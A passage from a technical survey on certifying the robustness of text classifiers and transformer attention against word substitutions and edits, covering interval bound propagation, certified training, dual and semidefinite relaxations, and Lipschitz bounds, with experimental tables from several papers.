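$$f_i = v_i\,\Lambda(s_i - g_{i-1}) + f_{i-1}\,\Lambda(g_{i-1} - s_i), \qquad g_i = \log\!\big(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\big).$$

Here $f_i$ is the weighted average of the values read so far, and $g_i$ is the logarithm of their total weight before normalisation. With scores 1 and 0 and values 2 and −1, the second step gives $-1 \times 0.27 + 2 \times 0.73 = 1.19$, the same output as ordinary attention. Each step needs only the results of the previous one, so ARC's groups can be used again.

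The two factors $\Lambda$ in each step always add up to 1, but intervals don't preserve this. If $v_i$ and $f_{i-1}$ both equal 1 and each factor lies between 0.2 and 0.8, interval arithmetic allows an average from 0.4 to 1.6. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrite the step so that only one factor appears,

$$f_i = f_{i-1} + (v_i - f_{i-1})\,\Lambda(s_i - g_{i-1}),$$

which gives exactly 1 in this case. They also compute a version with the other factor and keep the overlap of the two intervals.

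A prototype was tested on SST-2 with up to two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions. The model had one layer, two heads and no layer normalisation. It was also run on every permitted version of each sentence, so the true robust accuracy is known.

| Training | Unaltered text | True robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.9% | 63.3% | 9.1% |
| Data augmentation | 80.5% | 67.3% | 9.0% |
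| Examples from HotFlip added | 79.8% | 71.2% | 14.2% |
| Certified with ARC-Tran | 79.2% | 72.7% | 64.8% |

Certified training raised certified accuracy by almost 56 points but true robust accuracy by only 9. Most of the improvement came from making the model easier to bound rather than much harder to attack. Compared with HotFlip training, the gain in true robust accuracy was 1.5 points. For a short sentence with few edits, one can test every version, so the practical value of certified training depends on whether it also works when there are too many versions to test.

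Zhang and colleagues note that their transformer had higher certified and true robust accuracy than the LSTM in the earlier ARC work, but was less accurate on unaltered text. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' results, linear bounds could certify a normally trained transformer but not a single sentence for a normally trained LSTM. A likely reason is that the LSTM is deeper, since the first of 32 words passes through 32 rounds of products and activations before the final state, while a one-layer transformer attends to it directly.

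That advantage shrinks as the transformer gets more layers. Neither experiment tests this, because both certifiably trained transformers have only one layer. ARC-Tran's rewriting applies to a single layer and gives up the parallel computation that makes attention fast. Zhao, Ma and colleagues warn in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) that interval bounds can loosen exponentially with depth and are therefore poorly suited to transformers. They use IBP only for a shallow encoder and protect the deeper network that follows with random noise.

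### Pretrained models

Most text classifiers in use start from a pretrained model, and certified training works poorly on these models, partly because their bounds are too loose to be useful even before fine-tuning begins. For a single attention head of GPT-2 small, Ataei found that IBP's median gap was between 5.7 and 19 times the output's actual range, at radii of 0.1% to 2%. The interval on a classifier's margin would be far wider after twelve layers.

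A loose bound gives a poor training signal. If the lower bound on the margin is −1,000, the loss is about 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the width of the intervals. An easy way to reduce the loss is to shrink the weights, but this also destroys much of what the model learned in pretraining.

The usual remedy is to start training with tiny perturbations and enlarge them slowly. For the three-layer Yelp transformer of Shi and colleagues, however, IBP's certified radius was less than a billionth of the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction. A schedule for that model would have to begin near this radius and keep the bounds from becoming too loose while the perturbations grew more than a billionfold.

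A model trained from scratch can adapt its weights while the perturbations grow, as the one-layer models did. For a large language model, this would mean repeating pretraining. If the overhead measured on small models carried over, each pass through the data would take two to five times as long, and the model could lose considerable accuracy. Ataei proposes, but has not tested, a training penalty that limits how strongly a head's scores and values respond to its input, since these quantities control how accurately his method can certify the head.

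Adversarial training in the embedding space avoids these problems because it needs no bounds. It applies the method of Mądry and colleagues to word vectors. A few gradient steps shift each vector within a small region to raise the loss, and the model then trains on the shifted vectors. Each gradient step requires one more forward and backward pass through the network, whatever its depth, so the method works on unmodified pretrained models.

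But this training gives no certificate, because the gradient steps can miss the worst point in the region. It also does not make a model easy to certify afterwards, because the loss does not reward narrow bounds. The HotFlip model in the last table was trained on real edits instead of shifted vectors, but it has the same problem. It was robust on 71.2% of sentences, and ARC-Tran could prove this for only 14.2%.

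## Dual and conic relaxations that keep operations coupled

Certified training changes the network so that loose bounds become useful. For a network that is already trained, a verifier can instead bound several operations together, so that the limits on one also restrict the others. In a text model, the two most important constraints are that the weights on the permitted words at a position sum to one, and that a key's score and value come from the same word. In an earlier example with two keys, bounding the score and the value separately gave a lower bound of −0.731, while the true minimum was −0.269. A dual method should penalise solutions that violate either constraint.

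### A dual for any layered network

Wong and Kolter's dual starts from the triangle relaxation of ReLU. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the network's equations instead, so its method also works for other activations. The method computes an upper bound on the largest violation of a property, such as the largest lead a rival class can gain over the correct one.

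Suppose layer $l$ computes $z^l = W^l x^l + b^l$ and then $x^{l+1} = h(z^l)$, where $h$ acts on each unit separately. Dvijotham and colleagues let both equations fail and add a penalty for each failure:

$$\max_{x,z}\; c^{\top}h(z^{L-1}) + d + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (\mu^l)^{\top}(z^l - W^l x^l - b^l) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-2} (\lambda^l)^{\top}\big(x^{l+1} - h(z^l)\big).$$

By weak duality, the maximum is a valid upper bound for any choice of the multipliers $\mu$ and $\lambda$.

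With the equations gone, the problem splits into small parts. For each hidden unit, the program maximises $\mu z - \lambda h(z)$ over an interval, which has a closed-form solution for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units. Each coordinate of a hidden $x^l$ takes a value at one end of its range. At the input, the program maximises a linear function over the permitted inputs. This step can be solved exactly when each position has a list of allowed words, even with a limit on the number of changes, so the method does not need a box around the words.

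The bound is convex in the multipliers, so a program can improve it step by step and stop at any time with a valid bound. On small image classifiers with tanh and sigmoid units, Dvijotham and colleagues obtained nearly tight bounds for changes of up to two brightness steps per pixel.

For ReLU networks, however, the best multipliers give the same bound as the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every ReLU. Salman and colleagues proved that this dual cannot give a tighter bound than the single-neuron barrier allows. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) notes that their result covers every activation that acts on one unit at a time.

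Attention does not act on one unit at a time. If the verifier treats a whole head as one layer, the corresponding part of the dual is to maximise

$$\lambda^{\top}\,\mathrm{head}(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \sum_j \mu_j^{\top}x_j$$

over all the token vectors at once. Setting every $\mu_j$ to zero leaves the problem of finding the head's largest output, which is NP-hard when the tokens vary in boxes. The verifier can avoid this by splitting the head into single products. The maximum of $\mu_q q + \mu_k k - \lambda qk$ over a box is always at one of the four corners, so each part is then trivial. But the best multipliers now give only what the McCormick planes give, because nothing except linear penalties connects one product to another.

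### Multipliers that are functions

Linear penalties also cannot exclude the points between words, because a linear function has the same maximum over a list of words as over their convex hull.

Take the earlier example of a word with two permitted versions, embedded as −1 and 1, and a network that computes $|z|$. Both words give 1, but the hull includes $z=0$, where the output is 0. To bound the output from below with a linear penalty, the dual adds two minima:

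$$\min_{x \in \{-1,1\}} \theta x \;+\; \min_{z \in [-1,1]} \big(|z| - \theta z\big).$$

The first minimum is $-|\theta|$ and the second is at most 0, so no $\theta$ gives a bound above 0. Replacing $\theta x$ and $\theta z$ with $x^2$ and $z^2$ changes the first minimum to 1 and the second to 0, so the bound becomes 1, which is exact.

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, allow any function as a multiplier. For a network with layers $F_0, \dots, F_{K-1}$ and a final quantity $c(x_K)$, their bound is

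$$\max_{x_0} \lambda_1(F_0(x_0)) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max_{x_k}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(F_k(x_k)) - \lambda_k(x_k)\big] + \max_{x_K}\big[c(x_K) - \lambda_K(x_K)\big].$$

In a real run, $x_{k+1} = F_k(x_k)$, so all the $\lambda$ terms cancel and only $c(x_K)$ remains. Letting each part choose its own $x_k$ can only raise the total, so the bound is valid for every choice of functions. (Berrada and colleagues designed the method for networks with random layers, where $\lambda_{k+1}$ is averaged over the layer's possible outputs.)

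The bound is also exact if $\lambda_K = c$ and every earlier $\lambda_k$ equals $\lambda_{k+1}$ applied after $F_k$, so that each multiplier computes the rest of the network. All the later maxima are then zero, but the first is the original verification problem, so verification is no easier. Richer functions tighten the bound but make the separate maximisations harder. For attention, a useful multiplier would have to capture how scores and values vary together while keeping the maximisations solvable.

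Berrada and colleagues tested fairly simple multipliers on image classifiers. For a Bayesian network, whose weights are random, they raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 60.2% to 74.6%. They did not test attention.

### Keeping the word weights beyond the first layer

For some text models, a relaxation can use the simplex directly. Harkirat Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*, derived one for networks whose activation $\sigma$ is convex and acts on each unit separately, as ReLU does. Suppose a unit receives the input $z_i$ for word $i$, and the words have weights $w_i$ that sum to one. Its output $y$ then satisfies

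$$\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_iz_i\Big) \;\leq\; y \;\leq\; \sum_i w_i\,\sigma(z_i).$$

The upper bound is exact at every word and linear in between. Together, the two bounds describe the smallest convex set containing the unit's outputs over the simplex.

This relaxation overcomes the single-neuron barrier because it keeps the word weights, while a triangle keeps only the lowest and highest input to each unit. Suppose three words give one ReLU the inputs 1, 0 and −1, and another the inputs 0, −1 and 1. Their outputs sum to 1, 0 and 1 for the three words. Triangles give an upper bound of 1.5 on the sum. This bound is reached at the first word, where the second ReLU receives 0 but its triangle allows an output of 0.5. The new relaxation bounds the sum by $w_1 + w_3$, which is at most 1.

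The next layer's inputs must also lie in a simplex. The sum of a layer's outputs is a convex function of the word weights, so its maximum is at one of the words. Dividing the outputs by that maximum makes their sum at most one. In the example, the maximum is 1, although the separate ranges would allow a sum of 2. Singh and colleagues repeat this step through the network, adding one upper bound per unit, so the size of the relaxation grows only linearly with the size of the network. Anderson and colleagues had earlier found the exact convex hull for a ReLU over a box, but it needs exponentially many inequalities.

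The relaxation still includes mixtures of words. In the example with embeddings −1 and 1, it gives the correct upper limit of 1 but a lower limit of 0. In later layers, the corners also stop representing words. At each corner, a single unit takes the whole permitted total while the others output zero, which may never happen for a real text.

To compute a bound, Singh and colleagues mix the new upper bound with the edge of the triangle and optimise the mixture by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN optimises slopes. One evaluation takes about as much computation as two backward passes through the network. They compared this method with the same solver using only triangles, on networks that had not been trained for certification. The image tasks limit the sum of absolute pixel changes, and this limit also becomes a simplex constraint after a change of variables. In the Food-101 tasks, the attacker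 may replace a recipe's text with any other text but cannot change the photograph.

| Network | Unaltered accuracy | Under attack | Certified, triangles only | Certified, simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, wide | 98.8% | 98.2% | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 75.1% | 73.5% | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 72.1% | 69.8% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VNN-COMP big | 83.6% | 82.3% | 60.0% | 66.4% |
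| Food-101, model A | 86.3% | 84.7% | 17.9% | 42.2% |
| Food-101, model B | 87.3% | 84.5% | 8.0% | 32.8% |
| Food-101, model C | 92.3% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The simplex bounds took no longer to compute than the triangle bounds, at most 0.08 seconds per example. For the MNIST network, a commercial solver needed 72 seconds per image to solve the same relaxation fully and certified only 0.6 points more. The remaining gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is therefore mostly due to the relaxation or to missed attacks, rather than the solver.

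The Food-101 results show a large improvement in the bounds but little practical benefit. A classifier that used only the photograph reached 87.8% accuracy, all of it certified because changes to the text cannot affect its predictions. Models A and B were less accurate than this classifier even on unaltered recipes. Model C gained accuracy from the text, but almost none of its predictions could be certified.

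The text part of these models averages the word vectors, so a single simplex covers texts of every length and word order. The region that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues built for up to $\delta$ substitutions is also a simplex, but a separate word list at every position needs one simplex per position. The method also does not cover attention, where each softmax weight depends on all the scores and a product of two varying numbers is not convex. GPT-2's activation function, the Gaussian error linear unit, is not convex either.

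### Semidefinite relaxation

Products can stay in the problem if the relaxation treats each one as a variable. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang applied this idea to ReLU networks of any depth in *Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2018). As appliedAI explains in its overview, they first wrote each unit $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ as

$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq z, \qquad y(y-z) = 0,$$

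and each input range as $(x-l)(x-u) \leq 0$. These conditions are exact but contain products. The next step is to collect the constant 1 and all the variables in a vector $a$ and form the matrix $P = aa^{\top}$, whose entries are all the products of pairs. Every condition is now linear in $P$.

A matrix of the form $aa^{\top}$ has rank one, which is not a convex condition. The relaxation drops the rank condition and requires only that $P$ be positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^{\top}Pv \geq 0$ for every vector $v$. If $P = aa^{\top}$, then $v^{\top}Pv = (v^{\top}a)^2$, so this constraint encodes the fact that the square of any linear combination of the variables is non-negative. It links products that a verifier would otherwise bound separately.

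The earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ shows the effect. Its true maximum over the box is 2, and the triangles give 3. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the inputs to the ReLUs, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for their outputs, and $e_j = y_j - z_j/2$. The condition $y_j(y_j-z_j)=0$ becomes $e_j^2 = z_j^2/4$, so

$$e_1^2 + e_2^2 = \frac{x_1^2+x_2^2}{2} \leq 1 .$$

Therefore $e_1+e_2 \leq \sqrt2$, and the output $x_1+e_1+e_2$ is at most $1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. The semidefinite relaxation attains this bound exactly, so it removes more than half of the triangles' error.

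Attention scores contain products from the start. Suppose the changes to the query's token and the key's token are $u$ and $v$, and the non-linear part of the score is

$$u^{\top}Qv, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $u$ and $v$ each have length at most 1. Multiplying out gives $u_1v_1 + u_1v_2 + u_2v_1 - u_2v_2$. Each of the four products can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives 4.

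If the verifier computes $Qv$ first, only two products remain, $u_1(v_1+v_2)$ and $u_2(v_1-v_2)$. Both brackets range from $-\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2$, so the bound is $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$. The semidefinite relaxation can use the identity

$$u^{\top}Qv = \frac{\sqrt2}{2}\big(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2\big) - \frac{\sqrt2}{2}\Big\|u - \frac{Qv}{\sqrt2}\Big\|^2 .$$

The last term is minus a square, so dropping it gives an upper bound of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, and this bound is exact. Ataei proves that the semidefinite bound on such a product is exact for any matrix $Q$ if both changes vary in balls centred at zero. The semidefinite bound can be loose if they vary in boxes.

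| Region for $u$ and $v$ | Four separate products | $Qv$ computed first | Semidefinite bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls of radius 1 | 4 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Boxes from −1 to 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |

For random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the linear-programming bound grows in proportion to $md$, while the semidefinite bound grows only in proportion to $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$. In experiments, they obtained useful certificates for small networks trained against attacks. Some images remained undecided, and the attack had almost succeeded on many of these.

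These relaxations are hard to scale to large networks. According to appliedAI, the running time of a standard interior-point solver grows with the sixth power of the number of units, and its memory use with the fourth, so doubling the number of units multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16.

### A dual that never stores the matrix

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri et al., 2020) avoids most of this overhead by working with the dual. The method weights each quadratic condition by a multiplier and adds the weighted conditions to the objective, which gives a single quadratic function $a^{\top}M(\lambda)\,a$, where the matrix $M(\lambda)$ depends on the multipliers $\lambda$.

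If the variables are scaled so that each of the $N$ entries of $a$ lies between −1 and 1, the squared length of $a$ is at most $N$. A simple bound is then

$$a^{\top}M(\lambda)\,a \;\leq\; N \max\{0,\, \lambda_{\max}(M(\lambda))\},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. This holds for any permitted multipliers.

The program can estimate the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying $M(\lambda)$ by a vector. Each multiplication takes about one forward and one backward pass through the network, both of which deep-learning software already provides. Memory use therefore grows linearly with the number of units, whereas the full matrix $P$ would have 400 million entries for 20,000 units.

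According to appliedAI, this approach made semidefinite certificates possible for networks with about 20,000 units and two million parameters, ten times as many units as before. It works for any problem made of quadratic conditions, including those with products of queries and keys. It cannot handle softmax directly, because exponentials are not quadratic.

### One attention head as a conic program

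Ataei adds the exponential to a semidefinite relaxation of a single head. Each token vector is a fixed vector plus a change $u_j$ of length at most $\rho_j$. The goal is an upper bound on the head's output along a chosen direction,

$$\sum_j a_j\,(h_j + g_j^{\top}u_j),$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight of key $j$, $h_j$ is its original value along that direction, and $g_j$ describes how the value responds to the change.

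The program first finds a range for every score with a small semidefinite program. On GPT-2, these ranges were about a third as wide as those from a standard inequality. They also limit the attention weights.

It then collects all the changes $u_j$ and weights $a_j$ in one vector and introduces a matrix for their products, as in the ReLU case. If $u_i$ is the change to the query's token, the score of key $j$ contains the product $u_i^{\top}Q_ju_j$, which is linear in the matrix entries for $u_i$ times $u_j$. The output depends on the products of $a_j$ with $u_j$. The matrix entries for these products link the attention weights to the values they multiply, because the same $u_j$ also affects the score of key $j$.

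For the softmax, let $\tau = \log\sum_l e^{s_l}$ and $t_j = s_j-\tau$, so that $a_j = e^{t_j}$. The condition $a_j \geq e^{t_j}$ is convex, and solvers handle it exactly using the exponential cone. The opposite condition, $a_j \leq e^{t_j}$, is not convex, so Ataei replaces the exponential curve in it with a secant, the straight line joining the curve's ends over the range of $t_j$.

The secant's error grows with the width of that range, so the softmax relaxation is almost exact when the range is narrow. The secant is too high by at most 0.45% of the largest weight when the width is 0.2, and by as much as 20% when the width is 2.

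Further constraints come from multiplying facts that are already known. Since the weights sum to one, multiplying their sum by any change $u_k$ must give $u_k$ back:

$$\sum_j a_ju_k = u_k .$$

Every product in this equation is a matrix entry, so the constraint is linear. If a weight $a_j$ lies between $\underline{a}_j$ and $\overline{a}_j$, then $(a_j-\underline{a}_j)(\overline{a}_j-a_j) \geq 0$, which limits the entry for $a_j^2$. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite.

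Ataei proves that the gap of this relaxation is at most the sum of three errors, each bounded by a constant times the square of the radius. The first is the secant error, counted only for keys whose value can exceed the head's output, since extra attention to any other key cannot raise the output. The second comes from the product of the query's change and a key's change, and it disappears when the query is fixed. The third comes from the product of each weight's change and the change to its own token. The output's movement shrinks only in proportion to the radius, so halving a small radius roughly halves the gap relative to that movement.

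The small constraint on $a_j^2$ is essential for the gap to shrink quickly as the radius decreases. On synthetic heads, the gap scaled as the radius to a power between 2.00 and 2.02, but with a looser version of the constraint, the power was only 1.10 to 1.35.

The relaxation gave the exact worst case on a pair of keys like the pair at the start of this section, where one change raises a key's score and lowers its value. Ataei also constructs a head on which the gap shrinks only with the square of the radius, so no better general guarantee is possible for this relaxation.

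### Making the solver's answer safe

Solvers use rounded numbers and stop when the answer is close enough, so the value they return can be slightly too low. In an early run on 60,154 small semidefinite problems, Ataei found 230 cases where the solver's value was lower than the value at a feasible point.

He therefore takes only the multipliers from the solver and recomputes the bound from them. He covers any remaining error in the multipliers with the known limits on each variable and a largest-eigenvalue term, much like the dual of Dathathri and colleagues. By weak duality, the recomputed bound is valid even if the solver stopped early. On GPT-2, looser solver settings made the computation five times faster, and the recomputed bound was typically only $2\times10^{-7}$ above the solver's dual value.

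Ataei adds an allowance for rounding errors in this last calculation. He considers it generous but notes that a full proof would need interval arithmetic throughout.

### Comparison with bound propagation on GPT-2

Ataei compared the methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small using five English sentences. The table adds the other methods to the earlier CROWN figures for a varying query and now gives the median gaps as multiples of the output's range. The greedy linear program is the less compute-intensive certificate described earlier, which lets each key take its highest value regardless of its score.

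| Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Greedy linear program | Moment relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.0093 |
| 0.002 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.213 | 0.019 |
| 0.005 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.233 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.269 | 0.098 |

At a radius of 0.01, the relaxation overestimated the worst case by about a tenth of the output's range, while CROWN overestimated it by more than twice the range. The relaxation was tighter than both versions of CROWN in all 5,760 cases, half of which had a fixed query. With a fixed query, CROWN's gap was only 4.4 to 4.7 times as large as the relaxation's, so most of the advantage at larger radii appears when the query varies too.

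CROWN's gap has no proven convergence rate, but on these heads it shrank at least as fast as the relaxation's gap. The measured difference is therefore in the size of the error, not in how quickly it shrinks.

The extra precision takes much longer to compute. With a varying query, the relaxation took a median of 22 seconds per case, compared with 0.02 seconds or less for CROWN and 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for α-CROWN. The greedy program is a reasonable compromise at the larger radii, where its bounds were much tighter than CROWN's and it took at most a few seconds.

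Branching can tighten a loose relaxation. Ataei splits the range of one score in two and solves the relaxation for each half. On one sentence at a radius of 0.01, using 24 solves per head reduced the median gap between the certificate and the best attack from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range. Splitting scores narrows the secants but doesn't reduce the error from multiplying the query's change by the key's change, so it cannot always close the gap when the query varies.

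### What limits the method to single heads

The sentences had 19 to 22 tokens, but the comparison used a position near the start of each sentence, where the head attends to only five. The matrix for five tokens has 966 rows: 192 coordinates and one weight for each token, plus one for a constant. The median time rose to 115 seconds for 9 tokens and 382 seconds for 13. Time grows roughly cubically with the number of tokens, and at that rate a head that attends to 100 tokens would take about two days per case.

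Ataei proposes a smaller version that requires only the submatrix for each query-key pair to be positive semidefinite. Its size would grow linearly with the number of tokens, and the same guarantee on the gap would hold. He has not measured how much precision it loses in practice.

We can also conclude little yet from the certificates about changes to text. Ataei lets the token vectors vary in balls after layer normalisation, so the problem excludes the normalisation and the earlier layers. In the first layer, the exact method for word lists is a better choice. In later layers, the relaxation needs a region that contains every vector the permitted texts can produce, and computing that region reintroduces the losses from bounding earlier blocks one operation at a time.

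Each certificate also covers only one direction of one head's output and does not certify the model's prediction. The evidence on attention comes from a single recent preprint by Ataei, though he has published his code and the exact worst cases for heads with a fixed query.

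## Lipschitz bounds for attention and for text

The conic relaxation can take minutes for a single head, while a Lipschitz certificate for a whole network takes only one ordinary run of the model. Lipschitz certificates are hard to apply to text models because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded, and the constants known for bounded inputs are very large.

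### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a classifier's vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant $K$ in Euclidean distance. If the input moves a distance $r$, the score vector moves at most $Kr$. The margin is a difference between two entries of that vector, so it changes most when one entry falls by $Kr/\sqrt2$ and the other rises by the same amount. The total change is $\sqrt2\,Kr$, and no input within

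$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,K}$$

of $x$ can flip the prediction. With a margin of 3 and $K = 2$, the radius is 1.06. An upper bound on $K$ also gives a valid radius, though a smaller one.

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant $K$ is the product of its layers' constants. An affine layer $Wz+b$ stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most $\|W\|$, the largest singular value of $W$, since $b$ cancels when the outputs are subtracted. ReLU never increases a distance, so a network of these layers has $K \leq \prod_k \|W_k\|$.

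This product is exact for the earlier example in which each layer replaces $x$ and $y$ by $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$. Those layers preserve length, so the product is 1 after twelve layers, while the IBP ranges grew 64-fold. But the product can be far too large, because it multiplies the layers' largest stretches even when they are in different directions. Suppose odd-numbered layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and even-numbered layers do the reverse. Each pair restores its input, so $K = 1$ after twelve layers, but the product is $2^{12} = 4{,}096$.

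Brau and colleagues point out that a better estimate of $K$ alone is not enough, because ordinary training does not move the decision boundary away from the inputs. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore fix the constant first, usually by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, and then train for large margins.

### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this recipe fails for standard attention. The simplest case has tokens that are single numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, scores $x_1x_j$ and values $x_j$. The output at position 1 is

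$$f = \sum_j a_jx_j, \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}(x_1x_1,\dots,x_1x_n).$$

At $x_1 = 0$ every score is zero and every weight is $1/n$. Raising $x_1$ slightly raises the score of each other token in proportion to $x_j$, which moves attention towards the larger tokens. The derivative is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = \frac1n + \frac1n\sum_j x_j^2 - \Big(\frac1n\sum_j x_j\Big)^2 .$$

The last two terms are the variance of the tokens, which has no upper bound. For the tokens 0, $R$ and $-R$, the derivative is $(1+2R^2)/3$, which is 1 for $R=1$ and 67 for $R=10$. When $R=10$, moving $x_1$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 5.76. Kim and colleagues prove that the derivative is unbounded for heads of any size, and adding biases to the queries and keys does not bound it.

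Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the softmax on its own has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every $\ell_p$ norm, where earlier analyses had generally used 1. This doesn't conflict with the much worse result for attention as a whole, because attention multiplies the tokens together before the softmax and multiplies by them again after it.

A lemma by Ataei limits the total absolute change in the attention weights to half the difference between the largest and smallest change in the scores. In the example with $R=10$, moving $x_1$ to 0.1 changes the scores by 0.01, 1 and −1. The difference is 2, so the weights change by at most 1 in total, and at most half of the attention moves from one token to another. But the outer tokens are 20 apart, so this shift can still move the output by about 10. One factor of $R$ comes from multiplying the query by the keys, and the other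 from multiplying the weights by the values. Nair's smaller constant can at most halve the bound for a layer, and it doesn't remove either factor.

### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues repaired attention by replacing the product of query and key with a negative squared distance. With one matrix $W$ for both queries and keys, and $d_k$ coordinates per key, the score is

$$s_{ij} = -\frac{\|Wx_i - Wx_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

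In the example with $R=10$, the two outer tokens now have scores of −100, so they receive almost no attention, even after a small change to $x_1$. As a token moves farther away, its attention weight shrinks much faster than its value grows.

This requires the shared matrix, which puts every token at distance zero from its own key. With separate matrices, a token could be as far from its own key as from another token's, and its attention could then be split between the two tokens no matter how far apart their values were.

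The resulting constant is finite for unbounded inputs, but it depends on the number of tokens $n$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures distance by the largest coordinate difference, the constant grows like $\log n$. The main factor in the bound rises from about 7 for 32 tokens to 15 for 512. For Euclidean distance, the bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt n$.

Kim and colleagues tested distance-based attention on character-level language modelling with the Penn Treebank, an English text dataset. With a fixed learning rate, its best test loss was 1.008, compared with 1.017 for standard attention, and it trained stably with more layers. Dividing each attention block by its Lipschitz bound raised the loss at every depth up to 16 layers, for example from 1.168 to 1.246 with two layers, although the best deep model with this scaling reached 1.029. Making the Lipschitz constant finite therefore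 had little effect on performance here, but making it small increased the loss. The team wanted a small constant to build invertible networks and did not compute robustness certificates.

### How the constant grows with the length of a text

Words come from a finite vocabulary, and layer normalisation also keeps its outputs within a fixed region. Standard attention therefore does have a finite constant on the inputs that a real model can give it. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if every token vector has length at most $R$, the constant of one head satisfies

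$$K \;\leq\; \sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n},$$

where $W_V$ computes the values and $A$ combines the query and key matrices with the usual scaling. The bound grows with the square of $R$ and the square root of $n$.

The square root arises because all $n$ positions can attend to the same token. Moving that token by $r$ then moves all $n$ outputs by about $r$, a total Euclidean distance of about $\sqrt n\,r$. Castin and colleagues also proved that the worst case grows this fast up to a certain length, which is far beyond any practical text given the values they measured in BERT and GPT-2. They give another bound that does not depend on $n$ but is exponential in $\|A\|R^2$, which is at least of the order of 100 in these models. The bound is therefore around $10^{89}$ if $\|W_V\| = 1$.

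On extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the steepest slope at each input grew more slowly, roughly like $n^{1/4}$, for BERT and for a GPT-2 with random weights. For the pretrained GPT-2 it could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because token vectors were larger in longer texts. A certificate needs the largest slope over a region, so these measurements at single inputs don't provide one.

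The proven bound is too large to be useful in a deep model. With 32 tokens, $\|A\|R^2 = 100$ and $\|W_V\| = 1$, the bound is about 1,970 for one head. Multiplying the bounds for twelve such layers gives more than $10^{39}$, so even a margin of 100 would certify a radius of less than $10^{-37}$.

### A constant for edits to a text

A Euclidean radius around word vectors says nothing about insertions or deletions. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher measured the change in the text itself instead. Their method, LipsLev, which they describe in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, finds a number $G$ such that

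$$|m(S) - m(S')| \;\leq\; G \cdot d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')$$

for all texts $S$ and $S'$, where $m$ is the margin against one rival class and $d_{\text{Lev}}$ counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters. The certified radius is $m(S)/G$ rounded down to a whole number of edits, taken for the rival with the lowest result. With a margin of 2.4 and $G=1$, no two edits can change the prediction.

LipsLev finds $G$ layer by layer, so it needs an edit distance that works on the sequences of vectors in hidden layers as well as on characters. It uses the ERP distance, in which replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm. For example, the sequences (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2) are at distance 1, since deleting the 1 turns the first into the second. Comparing them position by position, with a zero added to the end of the shorter one,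 would give 3, because a deletion shifts every later entry.

The classifier embeds each character, applies convolutions with ReLUs, adds up the resulting vectors and computes the class scores from the sum. Each step has a simple constant:

- For the embedding, it is the largest length of any character's vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- For a convolution, it is $\|K_1\| + \dots + \|K_q\|$, where $K_1,\dots,K_q$ are the weight matrices for the $q$ positions in a window. Each input vector enters $q$ windows, once with each matrix.
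- For the final step, it is the length of the difference between the two classes' output weights.

Their product is $G$. During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by its constant, so that $G$ is at most 1.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested classifiers with a single convolutional layer. For each dataset, they trained three versions with different norms. The table gives results for the version with the highest LipsLev accuracy for one edit. They found the true robust accuracy for one edit by running the model on every text one edit away from the original.

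| Dataset | Unaltered text | One edit, true | One edit, IBP | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
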